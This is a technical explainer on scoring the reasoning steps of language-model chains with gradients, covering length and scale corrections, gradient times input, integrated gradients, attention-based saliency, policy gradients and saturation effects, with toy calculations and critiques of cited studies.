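Suppose a step has 16 tokens, and the gradient at each has a norm of 0.1. The sum of the norms is 1.6 and their mean is 0.1. The Frobenius norm is √(16 × 0.01) = 0.4, and the sum divided by the square root of the length is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. The last two agree here only because the gradient is spread evenly:

| Step | Sum | Mean | Frobenius norm | Sum / √length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens, 0.1 each | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
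| 64 tokens, 0.1 each | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 16 tokens, one with 0.4, the rest 0 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 64 tokens, one with 0.4, the rest 0 | 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

When gradients are spread evenly across a step's tokens, the sum grows in proportion to the step's length. The Frobenius norm and the sum divided by √length grow with the square root of length, so a step four times as long scores twice as high on both. The mean removes this advantage but penalises a long step in which only one token matters. The sum divided by √length favours long steps less than the plain sum does, and penalises a long step with one important token less than the mean does. Adding tokens with no gradient to a step doesn't change its Frobenius norm.

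Each measure corresponds to a different way of shifting the step's token vectors. The sum gives the largest first-order change in the target when every token's vector can shift by a small distance ε. The Frobenius norm gives the largest change when the total shift across the step has Euclidean norm ε and can be concentrated on the tokens with the steepest slopes. Dividing the sum by √length gives the largest change when a total shift of the same size is spread evenly over the tokens. The mean gives the change from shifting a single token by ε, averaged over the step's tokens. The Frobenius norm is therefore suited to comparing whole steps under shifts of equal total size, although long steps have more places where a shift can act.

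Length and importance are hard to separate in real scores. Wang and colleagues divide summed attributions by √length, and the segments they select make up about 33% of all segments but contain 45% of the tokens, so they are on average about 1.7 times as long as the others. Their explanation is that the unselected segments often repeat earlier text or break off. The square-root bias would also favour longer segments, by a factor of about 1.3 for this difference in length, so both explanations may be partly right.

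Nikankin and colleagues used the Frobenius norm without correcting for length. They labelled steps as important or removable, partly using gradient norms, and trained a classifier to predict these labels from the model's activations. The classifier's predictions correlated only weakly with step length. The correlation would probably have been stronger if length had dominated the norms, although the labels also depended on whether removing steps preserved the answer.

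Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, scale each token's row of saliency scores to sum to 1, then average over all pairs of tokens between two steps. They say this suppresses noise but loses fine detail. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* measured how much averaging can lose. In one of its artificial tests, averaging over all tokens of a training document recovered 1% of the documents that had taught the model a fact. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens recovered 30%, switching to log-odds recovered 35%, and combining the two recovered all of them.

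The top-ten rule made little difference on an existing fact-tracing benchmark, where it changed the result by at most six percentage points in either direction. The mean dilutes a signal more when the signal is concentrated in a few tokens. In "Three boxes of four make 12 pens.", most of the gradient may well fall on "12", and averaging over the sentence would then understate the signal. Keeping only the top tokens would help, but someone has to choose how many, and that choice can't be checked directly without known correct scores.

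### Number of steps

A share of 0.2 is exactly average in a chain of five steps and ten times the average in a chain of fifty. Multiplying each share by the number of steps corrects for this:

relative score(k) = n × share(k) = score(k) / mean score in the chain

The two steps then score 1 and 10. The correction matters for real chains because their lengths differ widely. On the same 500 mathematics problems, the chains analysed by Nikankin and colleagues averaged 68 steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 170 for OLMo-3. A share of 0.02 is 1.4 times the average share in a chain of 68 steps and 3.4 times the average share in one of 170. Length also varied greatly within each model. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation was 67 steps, almost as large as the mean.

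The relative score can't exceed n, so a step can score at most 5 in a five-step chain but up to 50 in a fifty-step chain. A list of the highest relative scores from many chains will therefore tend to favour long chains. Filler also inflates the score. If a model adds five filler steps with zero gradient, such as "Hmm.", to a five-step chain, the relative scores of the original steps double even though their shares stay the same.

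Dividing a step's share of the gradient by its share of the tokens is less affected by short filler steps. A step with 20% of the summed norms and 10% of the tokens scores 2, however many other steps the chain has. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses a similar ratio to compare types of token, dividing each type's share of the top ten positions by its share of all positions. When the scores are sums of token norms, a step's ratio equals its mean norm divided by the chain's mean norm, so it also tends to dilute a single important token, as the mean does.

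Comparing scores by position requires another adjustment, because step 5 may be the last step of one chain and an early step of another. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), which studies when components inside a model become active, places step i of S at (i − 1) / (S − 1), so that every chain runs from 0 to 1, and then groups these positions into eight equal bins. The same procedure works for gradient norms. But a chain of five steps fills only five of the bins, and its shares are larger than those of a long chain. Using relative scores prevents short chains from raising the averages in the bins they fill.

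### Scale

Raw gradient norms are not comparable between models, or between layers of one model, because they depend on the scale of the representation. Suppose one model stores a step's representation as h and another stores it as h′ = c·h, with the next layer dividing by c. The two models compute the same output. If f is the target as a function of h, the second model computes f(h′/c), and by the chain rule its gradient is ∇f / c. With c = 10, a norm of 0.4 in the first model becomes 0.04 in the second.

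Zhang and colleagues measured how the length of hidden-state vectors varies in several Qwen3 models. The length stayed fairly low through the early and middle layers and rose sharply in about the last quarter. The vectors were also longer when the models reasoned before answering than when they answered directly. Longer vectors tend to have smaller gradients, so a fall in gradient norms in the late layers may be partly due to the growth of the vectors.

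Normalisation layers are a main reason for this tendency. In most current language models, each block first divides the incoming vector by its size, so the block's computation depends mainly on the vector's direction. For example, let f(h) = w · h / ‖h‖ with w = (3, 4). The value of f is 3 at both h = (1, 0) and h = (10, 0), but the gradient is (0, 4) at the first point and (0, 0.4) at the second. The gradient is smaller at the second point because the same small shift turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. The gradient also has no component along h, because lengthening h doesn't change f.

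In a full model, this relation is only approximate. Each block's output is added to the unnormalised vector, so lengthening the vector makes later additions count for less. Normalisation can also affect the ranking within a chain, because steps whose tokens have longer vectors tend to get smaller gradients, even at the same layer. Converting scores to shares cancels a factor c that applies to the whole layer, but not differences in vector length between positions.

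One correction is to multiply the gradient norm at each token by the length of that token's vector before combining the tokens. In the example, both points then score 4. The product measures sensitivity to shifting the vector by a fixed percentage of its length, which is the same in both versions of the rescaled model. But it can give a high score to a token whose vector is long for reasons unrelated to the answer. Even after this correction, scores from different layers may disagree because they cover different routes through the model.

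### What a share conceals

Suppose the three steps of one chain have raw norms of (0.02, 0.01, 0.01) and those of another have (2, 1, 1). Dividing each norm by its chain's total gives shares of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for both. If the model ignores the first chain and computes the answer from the question alone, that chain can still have the same shares as one the answer depends on, so the step with the highest share may not affect the answer at all.

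Standardisation, which subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, conceals even more. The two chains above again get identical scores, and so would a chain with norms of (2, 1.99, 1.99), whose steps are almost equal. With only two unequal steps, the standardised scores are always 0.71 and −0.71. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying cases with missing images or other data, standardises its gradient-based scores but keeps the raw values when a case has three or fewer units. It explains that having so few values constrains the standardised scores and that standardising would discard informative magnitudes. The second concern also applies to long reasoning chains, because standardising discards magnitude regardless of the number of steps.

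Reporting the raw totals (here 0.04 and 4) beside the shares restores part of the lost information. When the target is the loss, however, a small total may only mean that the model was confident. Using the margin or the log-odds as the target removes this ambiguity for a one-token answer. Reporting p also helps, since a reader can then divide the total by 1 − p.

Another option is to divide the norm of the chain's gradient by the norm of the question's gradient. Both gradients come from the same loss and, for a one-token answer, share the same confidence factor, which cancels in the ratio. The norm over all three steps is about 0.024 in the first chain and 2.4 in the second. If the question's norm is 0.5 in both cases, the ratios are about 0.05 and 5, and the answer is far less sensitive to the first chain than to the question. If the question's norm is 0.005 in the first case, that ratio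 is also about 5, and confidence is the more likely reason for the small norms.

*CALR* (Wei, Jiang et al., 2026) uses this ratio to compare systems that reason in latent vectors. Each norm covers all positions in its group, so the ratio also depends on how many positions there are. One system has 32 latent vectors and another has about six. If gradients were equal at every position, the system with 32 would have a ratio about 2.3 times as high for the same question. Dividing each norm by the square root of its number of positions removes this difference. The two groups also need vectors of similar length, or the scale problem returns. CALR meets this condition for its own latent vectors by scaling them to match the lengths of ordinary token embeddings.

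A few questions with gradients close to zero produce enormous ratios, which can make the mean over many examples misleading, so the median is safer. Anyone publishing shares should also report the target, layer, number of steps and answer probability, along with either the raw total or the ratio to the question.

| Correction | What it removes | What it hides or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Margin or log-odds as the target | The factor 1 − p | Hides how hard a confident answer is to disturb |
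| Within-chain share | Any factor common to all steps | Hides whether the answer is sensitive to the chain at all |
| Mean over tokens | Growth with length | Hides a single important token in a long step |
| Sum divided by √length | Part of the growth with length | Leaves an advantage for long steps with evenly spread gradients |
| Share × number of steps | The lower average share in long chains | Leaves the effect of filler steps and a maximum that depends on n |
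| Standardisation | The mean and spread of the scores | Hides the total and the size of the differences |
| Gradient norm × vector length | Rescaling between layers or models | Leaves differences in vector length unrelated to the answer |
| Ratio of chain to question gradient | The confidence factor, for a one-token answer | Leaves differences in the number of positions and in vector length |

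## Variants that use more than the length of one gradient

Rescaling a gradient norm can't restore the information missing from it. The norm has no sign, so it doesn't separate a step that supports the answer from one that counts against it. It also doesn't account for the size of the step's own vectors, describes the slope at only one point, and is computed with the written text held fixed. Several variants address one or more of these limits, but most need far more compute than one backward pass.

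### Gradient times input

The cheapest repair multiplies each component of a token's gradient by the same component of the token's vector and adds up the products. For a step k whose tokens have vectors x_t and gradients g_t,

score(k) = Σ g_t · x_t, summed over the tokens t of step k

The score estimates how much setting the step's vectors to zero would lower the target. Substituting δ = −x into f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f·δ gives f(x) − f(0) ≈ ∇f·x. If the target is the answer's log-probability, a positive score means the step supports the answer. Computing the score needs no extra passes, since the backward pass has already produced the gradient.

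In the two-step example, with the margin as target, the products are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Zeroing each step lowers the margin by exactly these amounts, while the gradient norms were 1 and 4. If h₁ is (3, 0), the first step's product rises to 1.8 and it ranks above the second, as it does under zeroing. The product also doesn't depend on the scale at which a model stores its vectors.

The match is exact only because the margin is linear in the vectors. With the loss as the target, the product predicts that zeroing the second step raises the loss by 0.16, but the actual rise is 0.33. Normalisation can cause larger errors. The gradient of f(h) = w · h / ‖h‖ has no component along h, so the product is zero however strongly f depends on the direction of h. In a full model the product isn't exactly zero, but it may understate a step's effect.

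Signed scores can also cancel within a step. Suppose that in "Three boxes of four make 12 pens." the token "12" scores +0.5, "boxes" scores −0.4 and the others score zero. The step's total is 0.1, the same as for a step with a single token at +0.1. Adding absolute values instead gives 0.9 for the first step and 0.1 for the second. The signed total better estimates the effect of removing a whole step, because removal takes away its supporting and opposing tokens together. The absolute total measures how much the step is involved, but noise inflates it. If 64 filler tokens score 0.05 each with random signs, their absolute total is 3.2, while their signed total is typically around 0.4.

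Liu and colleagues included gradient times input in their tests on ordinary passages and translations, in which they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros. Gradient times input caused the larger fall in log-probability in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the norm of the logit's gradient did so in the other six. The falls ranged from about 0.8 to 1.8, and the difference between the two methods was never more than 0.11. One would expect gradient times input to do better than the norm in this test, because it approximates the effect of replacing a token with zeros.

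### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the slope at the real input with an average of slopes along a path towards it. For component i of a token's embedding x, Wang and colleagues compute

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (1/J) Σ ∂F(x′ + (j/J)(x − x′)) / ∂x_i, summed over j = 1, …, J

F is the model's prediction of the correct answer. The baseline x′ represents missing information. For it, Wang and colleagues use the embedding of the padding token, which software uses to fill empty positions. They take J = 50 points along the path. Adding up the components gives one signed score per token.

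If the average is accurate, the scores of all tokens add up to F at the real input minus F at the baseline. In the two-step example, with zero vectors as the baseline, the loss falls by 0.588 along the path, from 0.693 to 0.105. Integrated gradients attribute 0.160 of this fall to the first step and 0.428 to the second, while gradient times input gives only 0.060 and 0.160. The gap between the methods widens as the model becomes more confident. With vectors three times as long, gradient times input gives 0.002 and 0.007, while integrated gradients give 0.19 and 0.50. Integrated gradients stay larger because the path includes points where the model is less confident.

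This sum can also be used to check whether J is large enough. In the example, five points give a total 15% too small, and 50 points reduce the error to 1.5%. A real network is less smooth, so users should compare the total with the actual difference in F.

This requires J forward and backward passes instead of one. Wang and colleagues used about seven GPU-hours to score the chains for 817 problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with eight to fine-tune that model on them.

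The scores also depend on the baseline, and the points between baseline and input are blends of embeddings that no text produces. A model's gradients at those points may not reflect its behaviour on real text. In tests by Liu and colleagues, integrated gradients with a 20-point path did worse than gradient times input in seven of the 12 combinations, equalled it in two and beat it in three. For Gemma-3 1B on English passages, log-probability fell by 0.69 with integrated gradients and by 1.56 with gradient times input. But for Gemma-3 4B on translations, integrated gradients did better than every other method.

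### Strength and consistency of a segment

Wang and colleagues combine the token scores of a segment with N tokens into two measures:

strength = Σ |IG(token)| / √N

consistency = |Σ IG(token)| / Σ |IG(token)|

Consistency is 1 when all token scores have the same sign and 0 when they sum to 0. Four tokens with scores of 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.3 have a strength of 0.6 and a consistency of 0.33. Four tokens that each score 0.3 have the same strength but a consistency of 1. Wang and colleagues treat very high consistency as a sign of shallow text, such as an explanation of an answer already found, and moderate consistency as a sign of reasoning that compares possibilities.

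To select segments, they divide each strength by the chain's total and keep segments from strongest to weakest until their combined share reaches 70% (at first 80%). They then drop any of these segments with a consistency above 0.8 (at first 0.95).

They found that 30 to 40% of the segments held over 80% of the total strength, and they take this as evidence that long chains are highly redundant. The figure is less striking given that scores drawn at random from an exponential distribution would put 72% of the total in the top 35% of segments and 77% in the top 40%. The concentration was also the same in correct and incorrect chains, so it isn't a sign of good reasoning.

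A second check comes closer to measuring a causal effect. Wang and colleagues fed a chain to the model one segment at a time, forced an answer after each addition and sampled 32 completions. They used the proportion of correct completions as the model's confidence. Segments with high strength and moderate consistency raised confidence more than the others did. But they chose the 70% threshold partly because it maximised this difference, so the size of the difference at that threshold isn't independent evidence.

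### Does removing one segment underrate indirect help?

Wang and colleagues rejected leave-one-out, which removes one segment and keeps the rest, because it underrates segments that help indirectly. For the same reason, they rejected adding segments in order and recording the change in confidence, although they used this method in their own check.

When a later segment repeats an earlier one, leave-one-out can score both at zero, while integrated gradients credit both. Suppose the evidence for the answer is f = min(1, a + b), where a and b are the two segments' contributions and a = b = 1, so either segment is enough on its own. Removing either one leaves f at 1, so leave-one-out scores both at zero. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), f rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and then stays flat, so integrated gradients credit each segment with 0.5.

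It fails when the early segment helped by leading the model to write the later one, because both methods hold the later text fixed. In the two-step example, integrated gradients assign the first step 27% of the credit whether or not the model would have gotten the second step wrong without the first.

The confidence check can't settle the matter either, because agreement with it supports the segments that help immediately but provides no evidence about those that help indirectly.

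Another reason for caution is that about 40% of the selected segments come after the first segment that derives the correct answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that verification and further exploration matter. These later segments may well make the model more confident, but they can't have produced an answer that the chain already contained. They may also score highly simply because they restate it.

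### What the training gains show

The main experiment fine-tuned models on the full chains but computed the loss only on the selected segments. The largest gain came with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that always took the most probable token. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 46.9%, against 44.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on whole chains, a gain of 2.1 percentage points (the reported 4.7% is relative). The average output shrank by 18%, from 16,520 to 13,506 tokens. With random sampling, the gain was 0.8 points and the output was 6.5% shorter.

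| Text that counted towards the loss | Accuracy | Output length |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chains | 44.8% | 16,520 |
| Random third of the segments | 45.1% | 15,138 |
| Segments that raised confidence in the answer | 44.7% | 15,479 |
| Everything up to the first correct answer | 46.2% | 15,238 |
| High strength | 46.9% | 14,715 |
| High strength and moderate consistency | 46.9% | 13,506 |

Random selection is the most useful comparison. It accounts for little of the accuracy gain but almost half of the reduction in output length, so part of that reduction comes from training on less text, regardless of which text is kept. The consistency filter affected only length.

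The accuracy gain depends on a few problems. On AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, the score rose from 26.7% to 40.0%, which is four more problems solved. Each benchmark counts equally in the average, so those four problems alone raise it by 2.2 points, more than the overall gain. On AMC 2023, another competition set, the score fell from 70% to 60%. Two 7-billion-parameter models also improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though their gains were smaller in relative terms.

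Even a large gain would show only that the selected text is good to imitate. An 8-billion-parameter model judged that 49% of the unselected segments broke off unfinished, compared with 26% of the selected ones. Avoiding unfinished thoughts could improve training even if the selection had no link to what caused an answer. Larger models also wrote the chains used to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the 7-billion-parameter model that computed the scores only read them. Its gradients describe how its own prediction depends on the text, which may differ from how the larger models reached the answer.

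### Attention times gradient

A map of which steps draw on which others needs a score for every pair of steps. In Step-Saliency, Xu and colleagues build one from the attention weights. Let A_tk be the weight with which one attention head at position t reads position k, and let L_t be the loss on the token at position t. For each layer, with H heads, they compute

I_tk = (1/H) Σ |A_tk × ∂L_t / ∂A_tk|, summed over the heads

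The product estimates how much the loss would change if the head stopped attending to position k. In the two-step example, with the margin as target, the products are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. These match gradient times input because setting the attention weight to zero removes the same term as setting the vector to zero. In a deep model the two methods give different values, because a step's vectors also influence the answer through other layers and positions.

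Xu and colleagues then scale each row to sum to 1 and average over token pairs, which gives the value for step j reading step i:

M_ji = (1 / (n_j n_i)) Σ I_tk / (sum of row t), for t in step j and k in step i

where n_j and n_i are the numbers of tokens. They take absolute values because positive and negative contributions could otherwise cancel within a step, and they leave signed maps to future work.

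Dividing by the row sums cancels each token's confidence factor, but it gives a token that barely depends on earlier text as much weight as one that depends on it heavily. Averaging over tokens also favours short steps. If a 100-token question and a 10-token step each receive half of a token's total, the question's value is 0.005 and the step's is 0.05.

This method takes a lot of computation because each row has its own loss, so a chain of 8,000 tokens needs 8,000 backward passes. The software also has to expose attention weights that it normally avoids storing. Since the target is each token's own loss, the map shows how parts of the text depend on other parts, and only the rows for the final summary concern the answer.

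Xu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect responses to the same questions. In the early layers, incorrect responses concentrated their saliency on the current step and its neighbours, with little on the question, a pattern they call Shallow Lock-in. In the late layers, saliency on the reasoning chain faded in all responses but faster in incorrect ones, and the summary depended mostly on itself and the last few steps. They call this Deep Decay.

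Length may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues found that incorrect chains tend to be longer than correct ones for the same question. In a longer chain, the same total is divided among more steps, so the average link from the summary to an early step weakens even if nothing else changes. Length alone doesn't explain as easily why the links weaken faster from layer to layer.

### A repair that changes attention

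Xu and colleagues designed a repair, StepFlow, which acts during generation. In the first quarter of the layers, it raises a head's attention to the question during reasoning, or to the reasoning chain during the summary, whenever that attention falls below a floor of at most 15%. In the last quarter, it averages the value vectors of the step just finished and adds 6% of this average to the hidden state of the next step's first token.

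Accuracy rose for every model and benchmark tested. On AIME 2025, another competition set, a 32-billion-parameter model went from 54.9% to 66.7%. On a programming benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B went from 70.0% to 79.5%. Gains were small on benchmarks where scores were already near the ceiling (94.3% to 95.6% on one). The repair takes about 35% more computation for the larger model. Using the same amount of computation for longer outputs raised that model's average on the 2024 and 2025 competition sets by 1.2 points, compared with 6.8 for the repair.

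These gains are only indirect evidence for the saliency map. The repair monitors and changes plain attention, which Xu and colleagues describe as a lightweight proxy, and never uses a gradient. More attention to the question could help even if the saliency scores were wrong about which steps matter. The maps did look better after the repair, but attention is a factor in the score, so raising it tends to raise the score too. A direct test would block attention from the summary to high-saliency steps, then to low-saliency steps, and compare how much performance drops.

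The repair worked best in the outer quarters of the layers, as the maps had suggested, and extending it to half of the layers at each end reduced the gain. When the step boundaries were placed at random, only a sixth to a third of the gain on a science benchmark remained, so the division into steps matters. Xu and colleagues sorted the corrected mistakes by hand and classed 72% as lost intermediate results or forgotten premises and 10 to 14% as conceptual errors. Without the same breakdown for all mistakes before the repair, these figures don't establish that the repair favours one kind of mistake. Xu and colleagues call the causal link between the patterns and the gains suggestive.

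### Averaging over sampled chains

All the variants so far keep the chain's tokens fixed. Policy gradients let them vary by differentiating the success rate over many sampled chains. If R is the reward for a chain, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then for a vector h inside the model

∂E[R] / ∂h = E[R × Σ ∂ log p(a_t) / ∂h], summed over the sampled tokens a_t

The only slopes on the right-hand side are those of log-probabilities, which exist even though the choice of a token has no slope. Suppose a model writes a correct second step with probability 0.8 and a mistaken one otherwise, and h is the log-odds of writing the correct one. The slope of the log-probability with respect to h is 0.2 for the correct step and −0.8 for the mistaken one. If the correct step earns a reward of 1 and the mistaken one earns 0, the average of reward times slope is 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 × (−0.8)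 = 0.16, which equals the slope of the success rate with respect to h. A gradient through a fixed text would leave out this effect of h on which step the model writes.

*From Outcome to Representation* combines this idea with integrated gradients in a method called Integrated Policy Gradient. For each component of a hidden state, the method takes the difference from a baseline, usually zero, and multiplies it by the average policy gradient along the path from the baseline to the hidden state. It then sums these products over all positions in the chain. It replaces the raw reward with the advantage, which is the chain's reward minus the mean reward of its group of samples, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. The method scores neurons, or features that a second network extracts from the hidden states, rather than reasoning steps.

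Integrated Policy Gradient was better than fixed-text attribution at finding neurons whose loss hurts reasoning. To build a reference set, the researchers switched off random groups of neurons while a model generated its chain and noted which groups lowered accuracy most. In a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the neurons that Integrated Policy Gradient ranked highest had an overlap of 0.305 with this set. The overlap was 0.091 for integrated gradients, with the sampled tokens held fixed and the answer's log-probability as target, and 0.064 for a random choice. In a model with chains of about 4,000 tokens, the figures were 0.246, 0.066 and 0.064, which puts fixed-text integrated gradients barely above chance. The two methods also have different targets, so token choice may not explain the whole difference. Integrated Policy Gradient still missed about 70% of the reference neurons.

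Switching off the highest-scoring features lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 63.0% to 28.8%, while switching off random features lowered it to 59.8%. On a benchmark that needs little reasoning, switching off the highest-scoring features lowered the score only from 12.1 to 10.8.

The estimates are noisy because every token in a chain receives the same reward, including thousands that had no bearing on the result. *From Outcome to Representation* uses groups of three or five chains and ten points along the path, and scoring the mathematics model took two hours on one GPU. With a reward of 1 or 0, all the chains in a small group often receive the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the question is wasted. For example, if a model solves a problem 90% of the time, all five chains are correct in 59% of groups. A reward model that grades answers on a continuous scale avoids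 most of these ties.

As written, the formula differentiates each token's log-probability only with respect to the hidden state at the position that predicts it. It therefore includes influence through the choice of tokens but leaves out that hidden state's effect on later positions through attention.

To apply policy gradients to a written step, one would have to fix the text up to the end of that step, sample continuations, and differentiate their success rate with respect to the step's embeddings. Each step would need its own continuations, because they have to follow that step's text. The number of samples then approaches that of the resampling experiments by Bogdan and colleagues, which directly measure the effect of replacing a step. Policy gradients save computation when one set of chains can score thousands of neurons, but not when the task is to rank the steps of one chain.

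### Choosing a variant

The gradient norm and gradient times input come from the same backward pass, so a quick ranking of the steps in one text can reasonably use both. The norm is useful for judging how easily a small disturbance could move the answer, while the product is useful for judging what the step's actual content contributes. The product's sign matters when some steps support a different answer. A step that ranks high on one measure and low on the other is a good candidate for a removal test.

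Integrated gradients are worth the extra computation when the model is so confident that ordinary gradients nearly vanish, when steps repeat each other, or when the scores must add up to a known total. Running them with a second baseline shows whether the ranking of steps depends on the choice of baseline. Attention times gradient is the natural variant for finding the layers at which a later step uses an earlier one, provided the chain is short enough to run one backward pass per token.

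Policy gradients are useful for finding the neurons or features that affect how often a model succeeds. Resampling the chain from a particular step tests more directly than any of these scores whether the model would have reached the answer without writing that step.

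## Why a large gradient need not mean a large effect

Suppose a developer replaces a step's representation h with another vector h′. The target f, here the answer's margin, changes by

f(h′) − f(h) = ∇f · (h′ − h) + R

where R, the remainder, is whatever a straight-line approximation leaves out. The dot product equals ‖∇f‖ × ‖h′ − h‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the change. A gradient-norm score keeps only ‖∇f‖. It gives the steepest response that a tiny change could cause, and leaves out how far the real change goes, which way it points and how the slope varies along the way.

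The direction of a change alone can make a large difference to its effect, because these vectors have thousands of components. For a random direction in 4,000 dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/√4,000, or 0.016, so a small random change moves the target about one sixtieth as far as a change of the same size along the gradient. Real replacements aren't random, and the replacement for one step may line up with the gradient far better than the replacement for another.

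Ranking steps by gradient norm also ranks them by the size of their effects if R is negligible and ‖h′ − h‖ × |cos θ|, which combines the length and alignment of the change, is about the same for every step. R is negligible when the changes are small or the model's response is nearly linear. If R is negligible but the product varies between steps by a factor of up to 3, a step whose norm is more than three times another's still has the larger effect. When the norms are closer than that, either step could have the larger effect.

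### Direction

In the two-step example, the margin is m = w · (0.2 h₁ + 0.8 h₂) with w = (3, 4). Suppose h₁ is (0.8, −0.6) instead of (1, 0), which has the same length. The first step now contributes 0.2 × (2.4 − 2.4) = 0 to the margin, so setting h₁ to zero changes nothing. But the gradient with respect to h₁ is still 0.2w, with norm 1, and replacing h₁ with (0.6, 0.8) would raise the margin by 1. The norm correctly shows that a different vector in this position could matter, but it doesn't measure what the current vector contributes.

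A step like this has a high norm and a gradient-times-input score near zero. The remedy is to project the gradient onto the change from the original to a real alternative, by computing ∇f · (h′ − h). To estimate the effect of replacing "12" with "13" in the pens chain, one subtracts the embedding of "12" from that of "13" and takes the dot product with the gradient at that position. Each alternative requires only one dot product, but it must have the same number of tokens as the original, or there must be a rule for matching the tokens of the two.

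Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, show how much direction matters in a large model. They used multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly after rewording. When they shifted the output of one attention layer in the direction from the reworded question to the original, the model recovered the correct answer in 13 of 27 cases. Random shifts of matched size restored it in none of 108 attempts.

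Projection is less reliable when the change is large. Hu and colleagues also projected the gradient at a middle layer onto the change each rewording caused, and used the result to predict which rewordings would produce an error. A rewording that produced an error scored higher than one that didn't 68% of the time. When they used the margin on the original question instead, with no gradient, the figure was 87%. In a separate experiment with fixed reasoning chains, they overwrote part of the hidden states at the positions that predict a target phrase. The projected gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 73 of 82 cases, although they chose this analysis after seeing other results.

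### Saturation

Let a number a represent a step, and let the margin be m = 10 tanh(5a). The tanh function is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1. At a = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of only 0.009, but setting a to 0 removes the whole margin of 10. The gradient understates the effect by a factor of about 1,100.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that if changing a single feature changes the prediction, an attribution method must give that feature a nonzero score. They consider it a basic defect that gradients can violate this requirement. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone is responsible for the output being 1.

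Trained language models have flat regions of this kind. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually blended the hidden state of one short prompt into that of another that differed in the last word. When the prompts called for different continuations ("was very" and "was in"), the model's output hardly changed near either end and jumped in between. When the prompts had similar meanings ("a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust"), the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after longer training, and models with random weights had almost none. Several other model families showed the same pattern, but Gemma did not.

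These results suggest that a gradient better predicts the effect of replacing a step with a paraphrase than with a step that has a different meaning. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) confirms that models resist small changes to their hidden states, more strongly in some directions than in others. It also cites earlier work in which the flat regions became more pronounced when more layers separated the changed layer from the measured one. If that holds for reasoning chains, scores computed at the input embeddings degrade most, because every layer lies between those embeddings and the answer. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports a related structure, in which the layers pull hidden states towards distinct regions.

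The factor 1 − p in the loss is also a form of saturation. Using the margin as the target removes this factor but not saturation inside the model, which usually shows up as a low-scoring step whose removal changes the answer.

Averaging the slope over a path corrects the error. For m = 10 tanh(5a), the average over ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 is 7.5, and over 50 points it is 9.5. For a single replacement, though, one forward pass with h′ in place gives the exact effect. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), integrated gradients with a suitable baseline give the same result as this intervention, but less efficiently. Averaging over a path is worth the extra computation when the aim is to divide credit among many steps at once.

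Correcting the estimate with the curvature takes less compute, and *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* recommends it on the grounds that second derivatives remain informative where gradients vanish. But deep in a flat region, the curvature nearly vanishes too. In the tanh example, the slope and curvature together predict a loss of 0.05 instead of 10.

Exact recomputation works better where the source of the saturation is known. Attention converts raw scores into weights with the softmax function, which flattens when one position already has nearly all the weight. *AtP* (2024) found that, as a result, gradient-based attribution scores were far too low for many components that feed the softmax. It corrects this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear approximation only for the rest of the model.

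### Steepness without effect

The reverse error arises when a function is steep but its values stay within a narrow range. Let the margin be m = 0.01 sin(100b), with b = 0.2π, or about 0.63. The slope is 0.01 × 100 × cos(20π) = 1, so the gradient predicts that setting b to 0 will lower the margin by 0.63. The margin doesn't change, because the sine is zero at both points, and no other value of b would change it by more than 0.01.

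Suppose a chain has both kinds of step, with margin m = 10 tanh(5a) + 0.01 sin(100b). Step b then gets 99% of the within-chain share, even though removing it doesn't change the margin. Step a accounts for the entire margin but gets 1% of the share.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) argues that something similar happens in image classifiers. Partial derivatives fluctuated sharply between two versions of a photograph that looked identical, and nothing in ordinary training makes them vary smoothly. The paper proposes averaging the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. In the example with steps a and b, noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 reduces the average slope for b from 1 to 0.0003. The slope for a stays at about 0.01, so averaging ranks the steps correctly but does not correct for the saturation.

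The slopes for b cancel only if one averages the gradient vectors before taking the norm, because half of the slopes are negative. Averaging the norms instead would leave b with a score of about 0.64.

One can test for this problem by adding a little noise to the embeddings and recomputing the scores. If a step's gradient vector changes sharply while the answer's probability stays the same, its norm mostly reflects fine ripples. Averaging the gradient along a path from zero also gives b the correct total, provided the points are close enough together. Ten evenly spaced points all land where the slope is 1, so their average is wrongly 1. The usual check on the total exposes this error.

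### Redundancy

Gradients and single removals can both miss an effect when two steps feed the same saturated function. If the margin is m = 10 tanh(5(a + b)), with a = b = 1, the slope for each step is about 0.0000004. Setting either step to 0 lowers the margin by only 0.0009, because the other keeps the function near its maximum. Setting both to 0 removes the full 10. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) demonstrates this failure with a small network that has the same property.

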